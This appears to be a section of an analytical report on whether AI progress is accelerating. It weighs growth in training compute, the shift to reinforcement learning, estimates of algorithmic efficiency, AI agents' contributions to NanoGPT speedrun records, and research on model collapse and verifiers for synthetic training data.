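The leading laboratories can increase their computing power faster than the world total for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

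### How well outsiders know the training compute

The fivefold trend is less certain for recent years, which matter most here, because most laboratories no longer publish how much computation they use for training. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, it gives a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations and labels the estimate speculative. That fourfold range is nearly as large as a year of growth, so outsiders could easily miss a moderate change in the trend.

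*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates the size of the largest pre-training runs from the chips that companies are likely to have. The estimates are 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026, 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. The largest runs would therefore grow about 3.9-fold a year until 2028 and 2.2-fold a year after that. Nesov also expects unique training text to run short from 2027, which would reduce the benefit of each extra operation.

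A single model can also depart from the trend. Todd noted that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests it is about five times larger. A laboratory that trains an unusually large model gets some of its future progress early, and the next few models may show little improvement until the compute trend catches up.

### Reinforcement learning from a low base

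Total training compute can grow at a constant rate while developers change what they use it for. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that developers mainly scaled up pre-training from 2020 to 2023, then began to scale up reinforcement learning as well in 2024. This shift is the main alternative to feedback as an explanation for the faster progress since 2024.

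At first, reinforcement learning used so little compute that developers could multiply it by ten with little increase in total training compute. As an illustration, Ord supposes that reinforcement learning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for OpenAI's o1 and 10% for o3. The table continues that calculation, with pre-training compute set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Rise in total |
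|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8× |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5× |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2× |

Each row represents the same tenfold increase and, if the scaling trend holds, a similar gain in capability. The first two increases together require less than a doubling of total compute, whereas the third requires more than a typical year of growth. Progress should speed up during the first two increases and slow down once reinforcement learning accounts for a large part of total compute.

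The gains per operation are also small. Ord inferred from OpenAI's published charts that raising a score from 20% to 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition, takes about 100 times more compute when the model answers, or about 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. Combining several rougher estimates, he concluded that an improvement as large as the one between GPT generations would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord thought the industry had already made about that large an increase by November 2025 while no more than doubling the total cost of training, but a second one would multiply the total cost by a million.

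Reinforcement learning also taught models to reason at much greater length. Comparing two Anthropic models, Ord found that most of the improvement came from answers about 30 times longer, and only a small part from better performance at the same length. Part of the measured acceleration therefore came from using more computation on each question. Estimates of how much extra computation can substitute for a better model come mostly from mathematics, and they may not hold for harder work. An older model might fail at a long programming project that a newer one can complete, however much computation it uses.

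The dates fit this explanation fairly well. The ECI's estimated break in April 2024 came five months before o1-preview, but a breakpoint fitted to a few noisy scores could easily be off by that much. AI's help with research is less likely to have caused the change in 2024, because GPT-4's time horizon was only a few minutes.

If this explanation is right, progress should have begun to slow in 2026. *Improvements in ‘reasoning’ AI models may slow down soon, analysis finds* (Wiggers, 2025) reported an Epoch AI analysis from May 2025 that found progress from reasoning models could slow within a year. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 that July suggested that the model's reinforcement learning already used as much compute as its pre-training. In November, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 before the easy gains ended.

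There was no clear slowdown by November 2026. Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But a two-year average can hide a recent change. If the pace had fallen from 15 points a year to 10 at the start of 2026, the average since September 2024 would still be about 13. The time horizon is more informative about recent change. Its doubling time in November 2026 was somewhat longer than METR's January estimate, though on different tasks, and still far shorter than the long-run figure.

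So the forecast of an early return to the old pace looks wrong, though a mild slowdown remains possible. Reinforcement learning could still have caused the change in 2024, because as its gains that took little computing power ran out, larger pre-training runs, better methods or AI's own contribution to research may have replaced them.

### What could stop the growth of compute

Chip supply was the tightest limit in 2026. Rental prices for AI chips had been falling by about 30% a year, but Todd found that they rose by about 30% in early 2026, which is consistent with demand exceeding supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year and still were not buying enough computing power to meet demand. According to Epoch AI, chip production in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step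 that joins memory and processors. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026.

Electricity and building sites limit growth in the longer term, because a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that developers wait longer for larger amounts of computing power. A developer can rent a few thousand chips within days, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year.

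Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its computing capacity every seven. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion is then the largest site, the doubling time for computing capacity will have lengthened from seven months to about 11.

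Developers have also increased training compute by training each model for longer. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date when it is finished. Developers would then need to add chips faster to maintain the same growth in training compute.

Capital was available in 2026, but on conditions. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for infrastructure that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most lenders had some protection from the chip designer Broadcom or from Google if the payments stopped. Investors who lent $4.5 billion for chips without Broadcom's protection charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part of the debt, which also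 had first claim on repayment. A panel of cloud executives hosted by The Information disagreed, saying that capital had become the main bottleneck. Their companies have to raise such money themselves, often without revenue growth like Anthropic's to show lenders.

Financing will get harder as the sums rise. Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or draw on reserves to increase it further. Total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading laboratories cannot increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips keep improving at the recent rate. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach $2.7 trillion in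 2028 and more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

Local opposition is harder to assess. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. A developer can often move a blocked project to another town, which delays it. Because large sites take two years to build, most of the effect on capacity would appear in 2028 or later.

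### Subtracting compute growth from a capability trend

The subtraction requires a measure that gains a roughly fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. For the ECI, an assessor can estimate that number from the period before the change, when the score rose by about 8 points a year. Each year in that period, training compute grew fivefold, or 0.70 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, and algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold, or 0.48. Dividing 8 by their sum, 1.18, gives about 6.8 points for each tenfold increase.

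Compute growth therefore contributed about 0.70 × 6.8 = 4.7 points a year, leaving 3.3 for everything else. Since the first reasoning models, the score has risen by 14 points a year. If training compute still grew fivefold a year, it still contributed 4.7 points, and the remainder rose to 9.3. The total pace increased by 75%, but the part compute does not explain almost tripled. If compute grew fourfold or sixfold instead, its contribution would still be between about 4.5 and 5 points.

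Faster growth in total compute cannot explain the acceleration. To account for the extra 6 points a year, training compute would have to grow about 38-fold a year instead of fivefold. According to Epoch AI, compute spending is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. With better chips, that buys roughly 4.5 to 6 times as much computing power each year as the year before.

The total does not show the shift to reinforcement learning, so its effect has to be subtracted separately. Ord roughly estimates that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning had about the same effect as 100 times more pre-training, or 14 points on this scale. Spread over the 19 months from April 2024 to November 2025, that is nearly 9 points a year, more than the 6 that need explaining. This equivalence is an educated guess and the starting date is uncertain, but the shift seems large enough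 to account for the acceleration in 2024 without any feedback.

Reinforcement learning cannot keep contributing at that rate. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, its compute can grow only about as fast as the total budget. At fivefold growth a year, it would add less than 2 points to the ECI annually. If the ECI is still rising by 14 points a year in 2027, most of the difference will have to come from other sources, such as faster progress in algorithms.

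## Measuring progress in algorithms

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how quickly training compute requirements fall for a fixed level of capability. Most estimates include the effects of better training data as well as better algorithms, because both reduce the compute needed.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

One method tracks the least training compute that any model has used to reach a given score. If that minimum was 9 × 10²⁴ operations in 2023 and 10²⁴ in 2025, it fell ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. Few models score close to any given level, so the trend line may be fitted to only a handful of points. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) mentions a result of 30,000-fold a year, which is clearly wrong.

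The other method fits one formula to many models at once. Ho and colleagues applied it to the ability scores behind the ECI:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's improvement with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute, so algorithmic efficiency rose about sixfold a year.

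The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and fourfold yearly progress, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. With a smaller k, compute accounts for less of the improvement and algorithms for more. Given all the uncertainty, Ho and colleagues could only narrow yearly progress to between 1-fold and 50-fold.

### Comparing the estimates

The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others, which MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* summarises. They fitted a scaling law with an added term for algorithmic improvement to data from more than 200 language models released since 2012. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. They found no sign that algorithmic progress was speeding up or slowing down.

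That study covers only pre-training and ends in 2023. Its formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms on any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the formula cannot properly separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

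Later estimates are meant to cover the whole training process, including reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Whitfill and others of 3.5-fold progress a year. In his February 2026 Epoch AI article, Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He based this judgement on many weak estimates because developers publish too little about their reinforcement learning compute for anyone to fit a trend.

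The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher figure. It measures how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once a model has reached it. Later developers can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's outputs, so they can reduce the compute needed much faster than the leaders can make new discoveries.

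In order of publication, these estimates of algorithmic progress rise from threefold to tenfold a year. The increase is not evidence of acceleration, because the later estimates cover more of the training process and use different methods.

The choice of estimate changes how much of AI progress the analyst attributes to algorithms. Suppose training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold, so effective compute grows 17.5-fold. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

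log₁₀ 17.5 = log₁₀ 5 + log₁₀ 3.5

1.24 = 0.70 + 0.54

Algorithms then account for 0.54/1.24, or 44%, of the year's growth, and compute for the other 56%. The table repeats this calculation for each estimate, assuming each time that compute grows fivefold.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, pre-training only | 3× | 15× | 41% |
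| Whitfill and others, whole process | 3.5× | 17.5× | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues, from capability scores | 6× | 30× | 53% |
| Epoch AI article, whole process | 10× | 50× | 59% |
| MIRI, catching up | 60× | 300× | 72% |

### The 700-fold improvement since GPT-2

Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithmic efficiency partly by the 700-fold fall since 2019 in the resources needed to match GPT-2. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) explains that this figure measures training time on fixed hardware. Part of the fall comes from software that makes a chip perform the same operations faster, for example by using less precise arithmetic. The number of operations needed fell about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over the seven years.

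The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen by a similar factor, for partly different reasons. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who reproduced GPT-2's performance for about $73, down from roughly $43,000 in 2019. Part of that 600-fold fall comes from cheaper hardware. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimates that the price of an operation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024. That leaves a gain of about 60-fold from better software, algorithms and data.

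### Why the price of a given score falls faster

The price of using AI at a given level of performance has fallen faster than most estimates of the fall in training compute needed to reach that level. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, less than 18 months later.

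The price of getting answers from a finished model is different from algorithmic efficiency, which concerns the compute used to train it. Price and training compute can move in opposite directions. If a developer trains a small model for much longer until it matches a larger one, training takes more compute but each answer is cheaper.

Prices also depend on competition, the cost of chips and whether companies are willing to sell at a loss. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls by 66% per quarter at first, but only 32% per quarter two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for new capabilities until competitors catch up.

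*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove these other causes by looking only at openly available models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and adjusting for the falling price of hardware. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, this left a gain of about threefold a year. The 2024 estimate for pre-training is similar, but the 2025 figure measures the efficiency of running models.

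### Which improvements produced the gains

The 2024 study implies that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions responsible. They began with a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older version. The components included the optimizer, which adjusts the network's numbers during training, and the method for representing word order. After each replacement, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

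Most of the components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers then compared the full modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that processes text one fragment at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted advantage of 21.7-fold for the Transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Multiplying results from separate papers can therefore greatly overstate progress.

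Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into fragments, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each fragment. This brought the total gain to only 76-fold, about 1/290 of the gain they were trying to explain.

They found most of the missing gain by training Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The Transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's as compute increased, so its advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to an early form of the Transformer had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

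The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. An influential 2020 paper had led developers to make models too large for the amount of data they used. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that size and data should grow in equal proportion. At 2023 scale, the benefit was a factor of 3.7.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | log₁₀ of gain | Share |
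|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two changes together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the researchers could reconstruct. They account for about 72% of the whole 22,000-fold gain, which includes a further, unexplained factor of 6.5.

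These figures depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about 100,000 times fewer than the 2023 models used. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and LSTMs might scale better than the experiments suggest with equally careful tuning.

Better data may explain more of the progress than these experiments could show, since they did not compare data sets. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data is the main explanation. He cites the revenue of the labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, around $1 billion each, as evidence of how much laboratories value data. Epoch AI's article adds that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better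 data explains more easily than algorithms that improve with scale.

Gundlach is more doubtful about data as a general explanation. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, he estimates that, for a fixed amount of data, better data made training only two to four times as efficient between GPT-2 and its recent replications. Using data more sensibly, such as by not repeating the same text many times, may have brought larger gains.

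### What scale-dependence means for the research loop

If an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, measured efficiency can rise every year without any new inventions. For example, if one algorithm's advantage over an older one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows fivefold a year, the measured advantage grows about 1.6-fold a year. The advantage stops growing if compute stops growing.

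The measured rate also depends on which old algorithm the analyst compares against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always about twice that of ordinary Transformers, so by that measure the rate of progress is zero.

This weakens the argument that a research loop could run without new chips. With a fixed stock of chips, automated researchers would need to find new improvements faster just to maintain the old pace of progress. They might also need large experiments to recognise the best ideas, because a method that helps a lot at full scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

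*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) provides some evidence against compute being a bottleneck for algorithmic progress. It estimates that researchers could still have made half of the innovations in its catalogue if they had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. But the estimate counts all innovations equally, so if two changes produced most of the gains, that half could represent very little progress.

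Algorithmic progress that depends on scale could still come in a burst on existing chips. A laboratory with 2023 computing power that was still using LSTMs could have switched to Transformers and gained the full factor of 352 almost at once. Automated researchers could produce a similar jump if they discovered another design that good. But to sustain an acceleration without more compute, they would have to keep making such discoveries, and the history in this study contains only one of that size.

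### Human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT records

The NanoGPT speedrun offers cleaner evidence about algorithms because its hardware and target are fixed. In this public competition, contestants train a small language model to a set loss on eight H100 chips as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speedup, or about 6.5-fold a year.

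Most of this was catching up with existing research. METR classified every record and found that methods imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted methods 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the competition 1.6 times faster. The new inventions alone therefore made training about 1.3 times faster per year. Developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted at least one of these inventions, the optimizer Muon, which was created for the third record.

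Four of the 77 records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. One agent, Station, discovered that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months. METR rated the AI contributions as shallow or moderate and found no new research ideas among them. Recent records set by people looked similar, though, so four cases cannot show that AI has worse ideas. METR also could not tell how much people had guided the agents or how many of the agents' attempts had failed.

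In July 2026 METR (2026) tested how much agents could improve on record 78 on their own. Two experienced contributors said that a 1% improvement takes a person around 16 hours, which METR valued at about $2,500. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The best were slightly more than 1%, equivalent to about $3,000 of human work, but METR spent more than $10,000 on the agents. Most of that went on experiments, and METR thinks a better set-up would be cheaper but probably wouldn't produce much larger gains.

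Agents did better on a related contest that counts training steps instead of time. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes an experiment in May that gave two agents about 10,000 training runs. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

By August the human record was 2,600 steps. When Prime Intellect tested newer models from a starting point of 3,290, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the record. Opus 4.8, the best of the models in METR's July test, closed 39%. This suggests agents were improving quickly at such work, although none had matched the record. Some of the gain may come from models seeing published solutions during training, which METR warns about in its own analysis.

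All of this work used a model far smaller than commercial ones and a task with an exact score. The agents' results are therefore weak evidence about whether AI can choose good research problems or find improvements that matter only at large scale.

### Whether algorithmic progress has sped up since 2024

The speedrun shows no lasting acceleration. Since January 2025, the average percentage by which each record cuts the time has stayed steady. Gundlach thought progress had sped up by early 2026, but the total gain then rose only from 31-fold in March to 33-fold by July. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reported 82 records that month. Such a small, heavily optimised program may be running out of improvements, so this is weak evidence about the wider industry.

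Frontier models give more reason to think that algorithmic progress sped up, at least if the term includes reinforcement learning. ECI growth not explained by training compute rose from about 3.3 points a year to 9.3. At 6.8 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, this corresponds to annual growth in algorithmic efficiency rising from threefold to 23-fold. Much of the increase may come from the shift to reinforcement learning.

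Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If that gain came in one year, on top of the usual threefold progress, the year's total would be 30-fold. The rate would then return to threefold a year unless something else had changed.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to know how much compute developers used for pre-training and for reinforcement learning in recent models. Any error in the total causes a proportional error in the estimate of algorithmic efficiency. The fourfold uncertainty about Claude Opus 4's compute, for example, could turn an estimate of threefold progress in one year into twelvefold. Over ten years, the same error would change the yearly rate by only about 15%. Long-run estimates can therefore be useful even when researchers can't tell whether the rate changed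 last year.

Researchers can misjudge algorithmic progress if they assume that training compute followed its usual trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on further training of a smaller model. Researchers who assumed that compute had kept growing would have attributed too much of GPT-5's improvement to compute and too little to better methods. Cunningham and colleagues have asked laboratories to publish the training compute of their models since 2024, including the amount used after pre-training.

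## Judging whether models can improve on data they generate

The data loop depends on synthetic data, meaning data that a model produced. A model can write unlimited text, but that text contains only what the model learned in training, plus chance variation. The next model will be more capable only if the procedure adds something from outside, such as a check on which answers are correct, or uses extra computation to find good answers that the model rarely gives. An assessor should therefore ask where the new information comes from.

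Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, distinguish three ways for a model to acquire training data. It can select existing text, collect results from tools and simulators, or write new material itself. Selection can be valuable. In one example they cite, a small model trained on web pages filtered by another model reached 64% on a general knowledge test with 40% less compute than the previous best. But the information in that data came from the people who wrote the pages. Yang and colleagues also count any automatic process as self-improvement, even if it relies on outside teachers and verifiers, so a model that "improves itself" in their sense may not be able to do so alone.

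### Four ways to train on generated data

In distillation, developers collect a stronger model's answers and train a weaker model to reproduce them. All the new information comes from the stronger model. Distillation helps trailing developers catch up cheaply, but if the leading model scores 80 and a weaker one rises from 50 to 80 by copying it, the best score is still 80. The leading developer gains only indirectly, for example by distilling its large model into a small one that is cheaper to use in experiments.

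Copying a model's output also adds error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites a result that an estimate from synthetic data usually has twice the variance of one from the real data. The generating model already has random error because its own data was limited, and sampling from it adds about as much again. A model can also act as its own teacher if developers give the teacher information that the student lacks. In *π-Play* (2026), this produced a large gain in the first round but little further gain after the second.

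Another method is to have a model attempt each problem many times, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train on those. If the model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Training on that solution makes the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt. The new information comes from the problems and the check. This method produces no training data for problems the model never solves, and the most for the easiest ones. *Better, Faster* (2026) ran two standard versions for five rounds on medical exam questions. Scores rose and then fell, possibly because the models had overfitted to easy examples.

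Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers gets its information from the same sources, but it can also use failed attempts, by making similar ones less likely. It still needs some successes. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 3,323 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Their best version of ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the problems unsolved after 4 million attempts across the whole set.

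Self-play is meant to fill this gap with easier problems that lead up to the unsolved ones. One copy of the model writes problems and another tries to solve them, and training rewards the writer for problems that the solver gets right some of the time. In formal mathematics, the proof checker supplies the new information. Some self-play systems have no outside check and treat the solver's most common answer as correct. Training can then make the model give that answer more consistently, but cannot correct a mistake that most of its attempts share.

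### How repeated training causes model collapse

The idea of model collapse comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, along with errors the original would never have made. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to text about something translated into more than 100 languages. The damage was minor when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text.

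A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows how variety disappears. Start with a variance of 1, draw 100 samples, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, and draw the next 100 samples from that. Maximum likelihood measures the spread around the samples' own average, which is always at least as close to them as the true mean is, so it slightly underestimates the variance:

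expected new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance

The expected variance therefore falls by 1% a round. After 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of its original value.

| Round | Expected variance | Median variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The median is lower because a few runs where the variance grows pull up the average. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at 1. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance of each run still eventually goes to zero. This happens because random changes multiply from round to round, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value.

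Rare cases disappear first. In the original distribution, about 1 value in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 0.37 of its original value and the mean doesn't change, only about 1 in 1,000 lies that far from the mean. The equivalent in a language model would be losing unusual facts, words and ways of solving a problem.

Collapse is slow when each round uses many samples. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that a normal distribution takes roughly as many rounds to collapse as there are samples in each round. With a million samples per round, 100 rounds would reduce the expected variance by 0.01%. The paper also showed that a word that appears 100 times in the original text has at least a 99.99% chance of surviving ten rounds, while for a word that appears once it guarantees only about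 10%. Real training may lose information faster, because these results assume nearly ideal estimation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) found that biased estimation speeds up collapse, and that preventing it requires larger samples each round.

### Why studies of model collapse disagree

Shumailov and colleagues mostly replaced the old data with new synthetic data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data is more likely to accumulate, since human text stays available when models add to it. They compared the two cases in linear regression, a simple model that predicts an output from a weighted sum of inputs. If E is the error after one round, the error after n rounds is:

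- with replacement, n × E
- with accumulation, (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten rounds, the error is 10E with replacement but 1.55E with accumulation. With accumulation, it stays below about 1.64E (π²/6 times E) however many rounds follow, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch is a tenth of the data, so its noise adds only a hundredth as much squared error as it would with replacement. In experiments with small language models trained on children's stories, quality also got worse with replacement but not with accumulation. With an image model, the error still rose with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement.

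In the more pessimistic *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues found that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data in the same proportions eventually stops helping. In their simplest case, the error cannot fall below about p² × M, where p is the synthetic share and M measures how much the synthetic data differs from real data. At a 1% share, this floor is one ten-thousandth of its level with synthetic data alone, so it would matter only to a model that was already very accurate. At 10%, the floor is a hundred times higher than at 1%.

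The two papers make different assumptions about the errors in synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that each round adds fresh random noise, which partly cancels out as data accumulates. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that synthetic data differs systematically from real data, so its errors don't cancel out as more is added. They also assume that this difference never shrinks and that the synthetic share stays fixed as the total grows.

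The papers also define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean error that stops falling when developers add data. A model whose error levels off at 1.6 times its original value has avoided collapse only by the first definition. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, the model also never improves on its first-round error.

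Pre-training experiments suggest that the kind of synthetic data matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on natural text mixed with text rephrased by a model did not reduce performance. Textbook-style material written by a model often did, even when most of the mixture was natural text. This may be because rephrasing keeps the original author's content, whereas a generated textbook depends more on what the model has already learned.

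### What a verifier adds

Developers usually discard bad examples before training on a model's output, and two recent papers have worked out the effect of this filtering in linear regression. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a verifier that accepts an example if it is close enough to a reference model's predictions. The verifier's bias is the distance between this reference model and the truth.

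One round of training on verified synthetic data can provably make a model more accurate than training on its original real data did. The original estimate contains random error because the real data was limited. Rejecting synthetic examples far from the verifier's reference removes some of that error but pulls the estimate towards the verifier's bias. The model improves if the reduction in random error is larger than the added bias and enough examples pass.

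They also proved that, if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, repeated rounds bring the model to the verifier's reference, even if the reference is wrong. For example, if the truth is 0, the reference is 1, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the reference, the estimate approaches 1.

| Round | Error if the estimate starts at 5 | Error if the estimate starts at −3 |
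|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 0.88 |

The largest gains come early because each round removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the verifier's reference. Both estimates end with an error of 1, which is the verifier's bias. The estimate that starts at −3 passes through the true value in round 2, and further training makes it worse. A stricter verifier would bring the model to the reference faster but would not change where it ends up.

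Yi and colleagues saw similar patterns in neural networks. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. Its lowest score on a standard measure of image error was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had also been trained on those 60,000 images, and much of the improvement therefore came from the real data used to train the verifier. Generators with weaker verifiers levelled off early or got worse.

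*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, October 2026) analyses an unbiased verifier that compares each generated answer with the true one and accepts errors up to a threshold δ. If δ is small enough compared with σ, the random variation added to the generated answers, and enough examples pass, the error inherited from the original model shrinks by a constant factor each round. In the simplest case, the inherited squared error after one round is roughly proportional to (δ/σ)⁴. Halving the threshold cuts that squared error to about a sixteenth but halves the number of accepted examples.

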